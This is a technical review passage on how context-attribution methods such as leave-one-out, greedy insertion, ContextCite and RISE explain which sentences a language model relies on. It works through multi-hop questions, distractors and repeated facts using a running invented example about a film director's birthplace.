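A large loss could come from the missing information, the strangeness of the text, or both. A small loss suggests that neither did much harm on average. Pham and colleagues conclude, contrary to Hase and colleagues, that single deletions hardly need a more realistic substitute.

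The advantage comes from removing only a small part of a long text, and not every erasure method does that. In *Halden*, leave-one-out removes a third of the passage. A comprehensiveness test can remove far more than one sentence, and ContextCite removes half of the sentences on average.

Insertion also tends to select inputs on which the model behaves erratically, as in the Yueyang Tower case. However, a complete sentence such as "Mara Lind was born in Norway" is a far more normal input than a film review with half its words missing. The figures for deleted words therefore probably overstate the harm from leaving out whole sentences, at least when the remaining sentences don't use words like "she" or "the show" to refer back to missing ones.

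More realistic inputs can also produce worse explanations. Pham and colleagues examined a method that replaces each word with BERT's suggestions and averages the results. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of .9997, so the method mostly replaces "hot" with itself and gives it a score near zero. The score stayed near zero even when they randomised part of the classifier. A sentence that the rest of a passage makes predictable could also score near zero, regardless of how the model uses it.

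They also found that the usual tests can favor a method that alters the text in the same way as the test. On film reviews, one test deletes the words a method ranks highest and measures the model's remaining confidence, so a lower score is better. Leave-one-out by deletion scored .424 on this test, and the method based on BERT's suggestions scored .473. When the test instead replaced the words with BERT's suggestions, leave-one-out scored .507 and the BERT-based method did better, at .492.

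Pham and colleagues say that this bias could in principle also affect tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and tests that insert words. The bias weakens some of the evidence for the methods in this dispute. For example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite by deleting its top sentences, which favours methods that learn from deletions. A test that keeps only the chosen sentences would favour greedy insertion.

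### Whether newer models cope better

Recent language models have read far more varied text than BERT had, including notes, lists and broken sentences, so missing text might disturb them less, but the evidence is mixed. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged the inputs of five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy fell steadily as they removed more words, and it fell most on questions based on SQuAD passages, even though the words of the answer were always kept. A simple classifier could tell damaged inputs from intact ones almost perfectly using the models' earliest layers. Further training on damaged text generally helped.

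Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from pairs of sentences and asked models whether the second followed from the first. On MNLI, an older dataset, seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models, they kept only 14–29%. Size made little difference on MNLI, where two OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70%. On newly written pairs, performance fell less when the pairs contained verbal cues common in MNLI. So a model can do well on a fragment because the remaining words happen to reveal the answer.

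Damaged inputs also pushed models towards one answer regardless of the content. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most common answer to 52% of the intact MNLI pairs and 87% of those without nouns. It kept only 22% of its advantage over guessing by raw accuracy, but 49% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this preference. The same could happen in an erasure test. If shortened passages generally make a model favour "Sweden", removing almost any sentence will lower the probability of "Norway". Removing irrelevant sentences of similar length would help check for this effect.

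A model may also change how it writes its answer. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) stripped words such as "the" and "of" from questions. Accuracy fell, and answers grew by an average of 18 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a method scores the exact wording of a long answer, such a change could look like lost evidence even when the facts in the answer are the same.

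All three tests removed words, which leaves broken sentences. Models may find it harder to detect missing sentences. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at detecting omitted text, especially when little is missing, and do substantially better when placeholders mark the gaps. This gives some support to deleting a sentence without a placeholder, because the model may then treat the shortened passage as an ordinary one.

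### Looking inside the model

One way to avoid partial passages is to study the model while it reads the whole text. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit, or group of internal components, that a model uses to copy an answer from a passage. They studied Vicuna, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, and later Llama-3-70B.

Researchers wrote 1,000 passages containing a false answer, such as one that puts Seattle's Space Needle in New York. A model that answers "New York" must have taken this from the passage. They then ran the model on that passage and on an unrelated one, and copied the activity of one component from the second run into the first while holding the others fixed. If the probability of "New York" dropped sharply, the component mattered. Replacing the activity of about ten attention heads, the units that produce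 a model's attention weights, was enough to remove nearly all of that probability. When models answered from memory instead, more than 30 heads were involved, and the two sets of heads had little overlap.

One head in the first circuit attended mostly to the words of the answer in the passage. Basu and colleagues used this head to build AttnAttrib, a method that cites the sentences the head attends to most. AttnAttrib needs no extra runs of the model, and it located the source of an answer better than asking the model for a citation, comparing sentences by similarity or using gradients. They didn't compare it with leave-one-out or greedy insertion on this task.

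The method did worse on multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from .57 for one hop to .47 for two and .36 for five with Vicuna. With Llama-3-8B, the scores were .59, .51 and .43. Some groups contained few questions, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But a decline makes sense, because a head that finds the words of the answer should find "Norway" in sentence b, and there is no obvious reason for it to point to sentence a. Basu and colleagues suggest using multi-hop questions to identify a separate circuit.

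Defenders of removal can reply that seeing activity inside a model doesn't show that the activity affects the answer. Basu and colleagues' own results support this reply. In a second set of passages, they replaced the answer with a dash, so the model had to answer from memory. The head still focused on the dash, so AttnAttrib would cite a sentence that hadn't supplied the answer.

Basu and colleagues had to intervene on the model to show that their circuit mattered. Disabling the circuit lowered accuracy on three question-answering datasets much more than disabling randomly chosen components did. When they strengthened attention to the passage in the model's top layers for this task, the model switched to the passage's answer on 92% of the questions it had answered from memory. Such interventions also have an off-distribution problem, because combining activity from two different runs may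 put the network in a state that no real passage would produce. Basu and colleagues used an erasure test to check AttnAttrib on long answers, deleting the sentences it had cited and measuring how much less probable the original answer became.

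## Does the method find the chain or only its last link?

In *Halden*, sentence a, which names the director, adds only .10 to the probability of "Norway" when b is the only other sentence, but .43 when d, which gives a rival birthplace, is also present. Greedy insertion with a threshold of .8 stops after adding b. Because it never inserts d first, adding a would raise the probability only a little.

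### How insertion avoids the rival

Sentence d makes "Norway" less probable in every set it could join, so the greedy rule of Perez and colleagues always adds it last. In a 40-sentence passage, the search would add every irrelevant sentence first. A run that stops early never builds on a set that contains d, so it never reaches the point where the model needs a.

Probabilities also have a ceiling, which limits what a late addition can gain. For any set E,

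v(E with a) − v(E) ≤ 1 − v(E)

Once sentence b has raised the probability of "Norway" to .85, no other sentence can add more than .15, however much the model depended on that sentence in the full passage. The bridge sentence then looks much like one that only adds a little confidence, such as a sentence saying that Lind went to school in Oslo.

Insertion can also miss other sentences that matter because they rule out a competing answer. Suppose a contract lets the customer cancel with 30 days' notice and the supplier with 90, and someone asks how much notice Acme must give. The answer depends on the sentence that identifies Acme as the customer. But the customer's cancellation clause mentions only one period, so the model may answer "30 days" from that clause alone, and insertion would then stop without adding the sentence about Acme.

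The chosen set also leaves out whatever counted against the answer. A separate search for "Sweden" could find d, but it wouldn't show that a had almost cancelled d's effect in the full passage.

Insertion also cannot show whether the model reached its answer by the route that insertion found. The table compares the *Halden* model with a second invented model, which always favours the first birthplace in the input and ignores *a*.

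| Sentences in the input | *Halden* model | First-birthplace model |
|---|---|---|
| none | .20 | .20 |
| a | .20 | .20 |
| b | .85 | .85 |
| d | .10 | .10 |
| b, d | .50 | .85 |
| a, b, d (full passage) | .93 | .85 |

A search that stops at .8 computes only the first four rows, which are identical for the two models, so it returns *b* for both. The second model relies only on *b*, but the first also relies on *a*. The last two rows show this difference, because removing *a* from the full passage lowers the first model's score by .43 and doesn't change the second's.

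Some of the missing information appears in trials that a longer search discards. If the search makes three choices, it computes .50 for b and d at the second step and .93 for all three sentences at the third. The difference is the .43 that leave-one-out gives to sentence a. A program could save these values and report that sentence a undoes the damage from d. This works only if the search continues past b, which a search that stops at .8 does not do.

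### When no single sentence helps

A more careful model causes a different problem. Suppose it treats "Mara Lind was born in Norway" as irrelevant unless it also has the information that Lind directed *Halden*. Sentences a and b together then raise the probability to .95, but each alone leaves it at .20, so the first step of the search is a tie.

With three sentences, the search may find both a and b by luck, because once it chooses one, it will choose the other next. In a passage of 40 sentences, 38 of them irrelevant, a search that breaks ties at random will add about 13 irrelevant sentences on average before it reaches a or b. If it stops after three choices, it will have found both only about 10% of the time. Real probabilities are rarely exactly equal, but small differences hardly help, because the search would first choose an irrelevant sentence that happened to give .21. A rule that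 stops when no sentence raises the probability would return an empty set.

So greedy insertion works worst on the models that are best at avoiding confident answers when evidence is incomplete. The extra training that Vafa and colleagues recommend could make this worse, because it trains a model to give b less weight when nothing links Lind to the film. Removal works better, as Carter and colleagues argued, because taking either sentence out of the full passage breaks the pair.

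How often this happens depends on how cautious models are. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested 12 models of up to 32 billion parameters on questions with insufficient evidence, with instructions to reply "unanswerable" when the evidence was insufficient. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of these questions. Models like these will often answer from one link, so the search is more likely to stop too soon than to find nothing.

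Entailment models, which judge whether a text implies a statement, show the flat start more clearly. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) used one to check each paragraph separately against a statement that contained the correct answer. The model could not reliably pick out the paragraph containing the answer, because the statement depended on both links. Similarity to the question worked better, but it favoured the other link, the bridge paragraph. Over 543 HotpotQA bridge questions, it separated the bridge paragraph from distractors with a score of .927, compared with .796 for the paragraph containing the answer.

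### Trying pairs and keeping several sets

One way to address the flat start is to test pairs of sentences, as the bottom-up search in RAGE does. A 40-sentence passage has 780 pairs, including a and b, so testing them all is practical for a short text. A search through pairs can still miss a chain of three sentences, and finding a chain of four would require testing 91,390 sets of four.

Testing pairs helps less with the blind spot, because a search for the smallest sufficient set stops at b before it tries any pairs. A search made to return the best pair would find the right one in the *Halden* example, where a and b together score .95. But if the passage also said that Lind had represented Norway at a film festival, and that sentence scored .96 together with b, the best pair would contain two sentences about Lind's nationality and nothing about who directed the film.

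A beam search keeps several promising sets at each step instead of one. Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, trained a program that uses beam search to extract chains of sentences from HotpotQA passages. A separate BERT model given only the best chain scored 66.0 for overlap with the correct answers. Pooling the best five chains, cut to at most five sentences, raised this score to 70.3 and increased the share of selections containing the answer from 76.3% to 88.1%. The gain is worthwhile, although the five chains mostly contained the same few sentences in different orders.

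The program learned from chains that Chen and colleagues built automatically by linking sentences that share a name. The shortest chains to the answer averaged 1.6 sentences, compared with 2.4 in the chains people marked. Choosing the chain that shared the most words with the question raised the average to 1.9 and agreed better with the human marks. A preference for short explanations therefore tends to lose links even when the method doesn't use the answering model's probabilities.

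A more basic weakness of using a beam to explain a model is that it ranks sets by answer probability. On the flat start, a beam with five places has about a 24% chance of including a or b at the first step when there are 40 sentences to choose from. In a long passage, b and d together would score .50, while b with almost any irrelevant sentence would stay near .85, so the beam would discard the only pair that could show what a is for.

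### Questions with a way round the chain

A result that contains only the last link may be correct. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a version of BERT that could not combine information across paragraphs. It read each of a HotpotQA question's ten paragraphs separately and took its answer from the one that seemed most likely to contain it. It scored 67 on F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, while the best published models in the comparison scored about 70.

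One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. The reader is meant to get from the reserve to the bonobo, and then to its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it. People could take such shortcuts too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82.1 without the bridge paragraph.

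Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what made a shortcut possible:

| Type of question | Share |
|---|---|
| Requires both links | 27% |
| One link is enough because the distractors are weak | 35% |
| One link is enough because part of the question is redundant | 26% |
| Never involved more than one link | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% |

One question in the second group asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The passage mentions only one actress with a government position, so the film doesn't matter. This is a case of sentence b without d. Better distractors wouldn't help in the third group. One question there describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures at length, but the company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify the person.

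Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) give a more recent example in *CRiT-QA*. When asked in which county Mark Dismore was born, a model correctly answered "Hancock County" from a paragraph about the city of Greenfield. When asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently matched the word "county" in the question to the only county in the text it was given.

In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested how much the first link in the chain adds. They trained and tested one set of models on only the passage with the answer, and another set on the bridge passage followed by the answer passage. BERT's F1 was 77.86 with the answer passage alone and 79.15 with the full chain, a 5.8% reduction in error. Another model improved by less than a point. They concluded that existing models had limited ability to use a chain.

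They tested whether the bridge passages held anything useful by adding a component that explicitly compares the two passages. With it, BERT reached 80.77, making 13.1% fewer errors than with the answer passage alone. For the other reader, they also tried giving the component two copies of the answer passage instead, and most of the improvement disappeared. The bridge passages therefore contained information that a better reader could use.

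However, this test included no distractors. It compares v(a, b) with v(b), which differ by .10 in *Halden*, even though removing a when d is present lowers v by .43 for the same model. We should expect a small gain from adding a whether the model ignores the chain or follows it but has no distractors to rule out. The test can't distinguish these two cases, a limitation it shares with greedy insertion.

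### Disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, kept the distractors in. They also asked a harder question than Min and colleagues, who had shown that a model can do well without joining facts but not how far ordinary models do so. Their test for a question with two supporting paragraphs works as follows:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph, leave everything else, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
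2. Put that paragraph back, remove the second one, and do the same.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers.

If this answer is correct, the model could have reached it without having both facts in the same input. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. With k supporting facts, they test all 2^(k−1) − 1 ways of splitting them into two groups, and success on any one split counts as disconnected reasoning. In *Halden*, the two inputs are b with d and a with d. The first leaves Norway and Sweden tied, so the model can't reliably get the answer this way. Without d, it would easily get the answer from b alone.

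On HotpotQA, the language model XLNet scored 71.9, but only 17.5 points of that depended on having the facts together. A much simpler, older network also got about 17.5 points that way. Most of the apparent progress between the two models came from better disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the facts.

One objection to the test is that models may behave oddly on partial passages. Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test after training the models briefly on 1% and 5% of the altered passages, and the results hardly changed. They also tested a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, so it can only do disconnected reasoning. As expected, it scored almost the same on the test as on the original questions.

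They then made the task harder to solve by disconnected reasoning by mixing in passages with a supporting paragraph missing. A model got credit only if it also identified which passages were insufficient. The score XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7. They acknowledge that success on this stricter task suggests, but does not guarantee, that a model combines the facts.

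### Adding rivals on purpose

If insertion fails because it avoids d, we can insert d first. With d alone, "Norway" has a probability of .10. Adding b raises it to .50, which is below the threshold, and then adding a raises it to .93. The search now finds both links and credits a with the full .43 increase. To find rival sentences like d, a program could first run insertion for the model's second-choice answer, here "Sweden". This method still removes nothing from the full passage, but it no longer starts from an empty one. It approximates a test for robust sufficiency with less computation, because it tests the chosen sentences with only the strongest rivals instead of with every possible set of other sentences.

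The choice of distractors matters, because a paragraph can resemble the question without offering a plausible answer to it. Min and colleagues took 50 paragraphs similar to the question and replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the eight that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After retraining on passages of this kind, it recovered to 60.1, still without combining paragraphs. The score fell less, to 53.1, when the two supporting paragraphs were mixed with 500 others.

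*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds rival text that competes at a particular link in the chain. In one example, the question concerns a manuscript by Evan Hale's son, which is in the Harbor Museum. The added text says that Hale's nephew also wrote a manuscript, which is in the West Museum. The model then has to use the family relationship to choose between the two museums.

They tested current models by removing the evidence for one step at a time from questions a model had answered correctly, then counting how often the model no longer answered correctly. Averaged over DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, this happened in 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA, 17.0% on the similar dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue. The last figure is surprisingly low, because *MuSiQue* (2021) built its questions from linked single-step questions specifically to require connected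 reasoning. Removing background text of similar length barely affected accuracy.

One-link shortcuts can't explain all of this, because the removals included the evidence for the final step. Models may also have remembered answers or found them elsewhere in the text. Tao and colleagues therefore replaced the names in the questions and evidence with invented ones, then added rivals in stages. The table shows the results for 73 MuSiQue questions, averaged over the same three models.

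| Version | Correct with the whole passage | Correct answer lost when one step's evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Invented names, no rivals | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| With one kind of rival chain | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With a stricter kind | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| With both kinds | 82.8% | 91.3% |

From the second row down, the questions and the correct evidence are the same and only the rivals differ, so the rivals account for the difference between .10 and .43 in real models. If removing the last link always makes the model fail, then in a two-step question an average of 58% would mean that removing the bridge makes it fail only 16% of the time, and an average of 86% would mean 72%. These figures are rough because the sample also includes longer chains. Each row also counts only the questions that a model still got right with the whole passage, and the number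 of those fell somewhat as the number of rivals increased.

So current models do use bridge sentences when they have to. *REALHOP*'s larger set of 790 rebuilt questions gives a similar result, as the models lost the correct answer in 94.4% of removals. The rival chains also misled the models, and 64–70% of the wrong answers on that set were the answers at the end of those chains.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) also suggests that models can need every link. It moved the supporting evidence around in a set of 18 documents. Across five models, accuracy fell to the level expected for the worst-placed piece of evidence. If the last link had been enough, a badly placed bridge would have made little difference. Models that reason at length before answering did about as well with all 18 documents as with only the supporting ones.

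### Telling a shortcut from a chain

When insertion returns only one sentence for a multi-hop question, the model may have used a shortcut, or the method may have missed part of a chain. If the passage contains a rival answer, removing the suspected bridge sentence usually shows which happened. Removing sentence *a* reduces the *Halden* model to a tie between the two answers but doesn't change the first-birthplace model's result.

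If the passage contains no rival, leave-one-out has much the same blind spot as insertion. With only a and b in the passage, removing a causes a drop of .10. We could add a sentence about Jon Ek and then remove a, but that would test a different passage from the one the model was given. The result would show that the model can use a to choose between two people, but it may not have needed to do so with the original passage, which mentions only one.

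Changing passage a is often more informative than deleting it. If it said that Jon Ek directed *Halden*, a model that follows the chain should switch to "Sweden", while the first-birthplace model would stay with "Norway". But edits also cause a problem, which *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured in systems that judge whether a set of passages is sufficient to answer a question. The researchers broke chains by changing the linking name in the second passage only. In the example above, passage b would say that Nora Berg was born in Norway while passage a still named Mara Lind.

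A program that rated how natural each passage sounded on its own scored .997 at ranking the original above the broken version, where .5 is chance. The 11 systems tested scored between .732 and .998. A system can therefore appear to detect broken chains when it only detects edited text. Deletion can also be detected from simple features such as length and word overlap, which distinguished complete sets of passages from sets with one link deleted with a score of .922. The score was .568 when the link was altered instead.

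Han and colleagues address this by making a second edited version in which the chain still holds. In *Halden*, this would mean changing Lind to Berg in both a and b. The model should answer as well as before after this change, and worse when only b changes. If both changes hurt its answer equally, it is reacting to the editing itself. This comparison is still limited, because a program that only checked whether one name matched one title got the highest possible score on their stricter version of the test.

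### Bridges that help the search but not the reader

Someone who looks up the director of *Halden* needs a to learn that they should search for Mara Lind. Once they have b and nothing about anyone else, they can answer without a. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) is about generating test questions for search agents, which are models that look for documents in several steps. It notes that a bridge passage can help an agent find the answer and still be unnecessary for a reader who already has the final passage.

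Under their instructions for accepting a multi-step question, a linking quotation counts as required if a searcher couldn't find or identify the answer without it, even when the answer quotation makes sense alone. A separate check tested whether a reader needs every quotation to answer. Claude Opus 5 received only the supporting quotations, then the same set with one missing. Across five document collections, removing a quotation made it answer wrongly in 49–67% of cases.

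Many of the quotations the reader could do without may still have been useful to a searcher. The percentages don't show how many were bridges, because the sets also included questions without a chain, and some quotations repeated information from others. The reader was also given no distractors during this check, so it didn't need a bridge to rule out a rival. A removal test on a trimmed passage can therefore understate the bridge's importance, just as insertion does.

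An explanation of a search agent's answer may need to cover the search as well as the final input. Suppose the agent reads a, searches for Lind, finds b and answers. Removing a from the final input may not change the answer, even though the agent would not have found b without it. To measure that influence, we would have to remove a before the search and rerun the whole process.

### Needing both sentences without joining them in order

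Leave-one-out gives a .43 and b .78, which shows that the answer depended on both. It doesn't show that the model first identified the director of *Halden* and then looked up that person's birthplace. The model could have started with the two birthplaces and checked which person had a connection with the film. It could even have ignored the word "directed" and chosen the person named most often in the passage. Mara Lind's name appears twice and Jon Ek's once, so removing a would produce the same tie. Changing a to say that Lind reviewed the film would reveal this last method, because the model would still answer "Norway".

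Trivedi and colleagues say that their stricter test has the same limit. It encourages a model to combine all the facts, but doesn't establish that the model combines them sensibly. Tao and colleagues say that their removals show whether the model still answers correctly, not whether it used a given step internally.

In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) found models that needed both documents but didn't seem to take the steps separately. They kept only questions that the models couldn't answer if any supporting document was missing. They then asked Gemma-3-27B each two-step question and, separately, each of its two parts. When everything was in English, 7% of its correct answers to the two-step questions came with a wrong answer to the first part and a right answer to the second. This rose to 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one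 document was in another language.

The model was still using the bridge document in these cases. When Meng and colleagues measured each document's contribution by erasing its words, the bridge document accounted for at least a third of the total. Adding documents on similar topics lowered the scores more than adding unrelated ones, and putting the answer document before the bridge document also lowered them. The reverse failure occurred too, with the model answering both parts correctly but failing to combine them in up to 18% of its wrong answers. Some of the mismatches may be due to how the separate questions were worded or translated, but an answer can depend on a bridge that the model fails to identify when asked.

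Evidence from inside models is mixed. *Read the Route* (2026) examined attention while a model read passages followed by a multi-hop question. Certain attention heads pointed to the entity behind each description in the question before the model generated any words. But at the last word of the question, where the answer would begin, the later bridge entities were much harder to detect. This may help explain why the attention-based method of Basu and colleagues, which looked for the source of the answer's words, did worse as the number of steps grew.

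*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports patterns in questions with more steps that are hard to reconcile with a model resolving the steps in order, layer by layer. It suggests that direct recall of an answer plays a larger part in weaker models and on harder questions. Removing sentence a can't show which account is right, because the probability of "Norway" would fall whether the model identified Lind first or weighed both sentences at once.

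## Repeated facts and remembered answers

Greedy insertion can miss a bridge sentence because it never adds the competing sentence that makes the bridge necessary. Erasure methods can also miss a sentence the model relies on, because removing it changes little when the model can get the answer from another sentence that states the same fact or from something it remembers from training.

We can see the effect in *Halden* by leaving out sentence d, about Jon Ek, and adding an invented sentence c: "Lind is Norwegian by birth." The passage now gives Lind's country of birth twice. We assume the model treats b and c alike.

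| Sentences in the input | v, the probability of "Norway" |
|---|---|
| none | .20 |
| a | .20 |
| b alone, or c alone | .85 |
| b, c | .85 |
| a, b, or a, c | .95 |
| a, b, c (full passage) | .95 |

Leave-one-out gives b a score of 0 because a and c still produce .95 without it, and c scores 0 for the same reason. Yet removing both b and c lowers that figure by .75, which is as much as the full passage adds over an empty one. Only a has a positive score, .10, so leave-one-out ranks the one sentence that doesn't mention a country above the two that do.

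Insertion finds only one copy of the repeated fact. Sentences b and c tie at the first step, so the search takes one of them, say b, and stops at .8. A longer run would add sentence a next and then gain nothing from c. Missing the second copy matters when correcting the document, because if Lind was really born in Denmark and an editor fixes only b, the model can still get "Norway" from c.

The Shapley value averages over many sets, so it splits the credit between sentences that repeat a fact. In a passage of just a and b, the Shapley value of b is .70. Adding c lowers it to .34 and gives c the same value, although b hasn't changed. The repetition does show in the interaction between b and c. With a present, the interaction is .95 − .95 − .95 + .20 = −.75, the most negative value possible here.

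### The but-for test

Courts often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without the act. Leave-one-out applies the same test to a sentence. Lawyers have long known that the test fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two people each light a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The house would still have burned if only one of them had lit a fire, so by this test, neither person caused the damage. Many courts make an exception for such cases.

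Some legal scholars prefer to ask whether the act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. With a threshold of .9, sentence b passes this test because a and b together reach .95 and neither reaches .9 alone. Sentence c also passes when paired with a.

But suppose one fire had burned the house down before the other arrived. Then only the first did the damage, even though the second would have been enough. Likewise, a model might take "Norway" from b and not use c. Deleting sentences can't distinguish this from a case where it used both.

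### How often a copy hides the evidence

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for repeated facts in two benchmarks of questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one, MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the test questions they could assess depended on a fact that the document also stated outside its marked source. They used the language model Claude to search for these copies. Two human reviewers checked a sample and found copies that Claude had missed, so the true figure may be closer to a third.

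Copies were most common in documents that include their own summaries. They affected 14 of 26 questions about financial reports but only 1 of 24 about tutorials. One question is about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in another chart and sentence on page 34. The benchmark marks only the first chart.

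Yuan and colleagues then tested how such copies affect erasure. They gave four models six pages that included both the marked region and at least one copy, and kept the questions that a model answered correctly. They hid the marked region first, and then every copy they had found. The last column below shows how many answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second.

| Model | Answers tested | Still correct, marked region hidden | Still correct, all copies hidden | Survived the first, failed the second |
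|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 55.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 46.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |

For 41–56% of these answers, hiding one region would therefore make it seem unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact it contained. The samples are small and, by design, include only questions whose supporting fact is repeated, so the percentages don't apply to questions in general. Hiding random lines of the same total area changed no more than about 10% of answers, so the effect isn't just a reaction to grey boxes on the page.

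InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. When the text search found no other copy of a fact, hiding its source should nearly always have stopped the model from answering correctly, but it did so less often than the check required. In most of the exceptions, the fact was still visible somewhere the search had missed. Missed copies make the last column too low, because it doesn't count answers that survive both steps.

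The verdict "unnecessary" is correct, but it applies only to the region that was hidden. Yuan and colleagues separate three questions: whether the answer depends on this particular region, whether it depends on the fact, and which statement of the fact the model used. Hiding one region answers the first question and hiding every copy answers the second, but neither test shows which copy the model used.

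They also ran the same pages through ContextCite, which randomly deletes pieces of text and fits one weight to each piece. When a fact had no copy, the marked block of text had an average rank of 2.7. When it had a copy, the average rank was 13.0 and the block received only about a third of the usual score. All the copies together scored about as much as a single source normally does. The score is split among the copies, as in *Halden*, and this can push the true source below text unrelated to the question.

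Some systems already act on such tests. One method, EVICT, hides the region a model cites and, if the answer doesn't change, makes the model decline to answer. With Qwen2.5-VL, and assuming the model cited the marked region, this would discard 86% of the correct answers to questions with a copy. DocAttriBench used masking to decide which region counts as the correct source. It kept 78 of 115 single-page questions without copies but 11 of 30 with them. Yuan and colleagues couldn't see its filtering records, so the cause of this difference is uncertain, but a benchmark built this way will contain fewer of the questions on which masking fails.

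When a text repeats facts, some segments can also be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. Trinh and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six related segments of text. Qwen3-32B achieved 78% of the accuracy gain from all six when it saw only the three that ContextCite ranked highest. Removing those three reduced the gain by only 19%, so the other three evidently provided much of the same help.

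This problem may also affect multi-hop questions, even though their supporting sentences state different facts. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) removed, replaced and duplicated retrieved passages for questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset. Removing both supporting passages hurt performance far more than removing either one. If every answer had required both passages, removing one would already have caused most of the drop. The result suggests that the models could often answer with one passage, perhaps by supplying the other fact from memory. Duplicating a passage often left the answer unchanged but still affected how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

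### Giving no credit for repetition

A method can also make the opposite mistake and treat a statement as more important because it appears five times. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) aim to prevent this in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. They imagine someone asking the way to a café. Two people say to turn left, a third says to turn right, and the person turns left. The researchers want an explanation to credit the first adviser and give almost no credit to the second, who only repeated the advice.

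Their method, RISE, scores each part of the context by

I(part; next word | all the other parts)

RISE scores each part of the input by how much information it gives about the model's next word beyond what the other parts already give. It then divides the scores by their total so they sum to 1.

The formula gives both advisers a score of zero, because each adds nothing once we know what the other said. Sengupta and colleagues prove this for exact duplicates and present it as a strength, since repetition earns no extra credit. But the first adviser, whom they wanted to credit, gets none either. In *Halden*, b and c would both score zero again.

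Their experiments don't show that RISE avoids the problem. In one test, they gave 30 prompts with overlapping passages to GPT-2, a small model from 2019. RISE and ordinary removal of one part at a time had identical results on both measures. On another set of prompts with repeated text, RISE divided credit among duplicates less than a removal method did, but more than attention weights did.

A score of zero from RISE means that a part can be removed as long as everything else stays in place. Sengupta and colleagues also suggest using such scores to shorten prompts. Deleting every sentence that scores zero, however, would remove both b and c and lower the probability of "Norway" from .95 to .20. It would be safer to delete one sentence and recalculate the scores before deciding about the next.

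### Removing copies together

If copies protect one another, the obvious remedy is to remove them as a group. Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data*, built this into a system called RAGonite, which answers questions from company wiki pages. It works as follows:

1. Group the ten retrieved pieces of text by similarity of content.
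2. Remove one group and have a language model answer the question again, several times.
3. Measure how similar the new answers are to the original one. The group's contribution is 1 minus the average similarity.
4. Repeat this for every group and convert the contributions into shares of a total.

The method compares finished answers, so it also works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

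With grouping, the highest-scoring piece came from the correct page for 79.9% of 364 questions, compared with 79.1% when removing one piece at a time and 77.2% when choosing the piece most similar to the answer. Grouping thus got about three more questions right than removing pieces one at a time. It raised accuracy from 78.0% to 82.1% when the answer was in a list, but lowered it from 84.7% to 80.6% when the answer was in an ordinary paragraph. The test is also coarse, because any piece from the correct page counts as a success and a top-scoring group may contain several pieces.

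Similar wording is an unreliable guide to repetition. If we put Jon Ek back into the passage, "Jon Ek was born in Sweden" is worded more like "Mara Lind was born in Norway" than "Lind is Norwegian by birth" is. A program that groups b with d and leaves c alone would remove the wrong pair, and a and c would still give .95. Wider groups would catch more copies but show less about which text mattered. Saha Roy and colleagues therefore chose a strict setting, which usually limited the largest group to two or three pieces.

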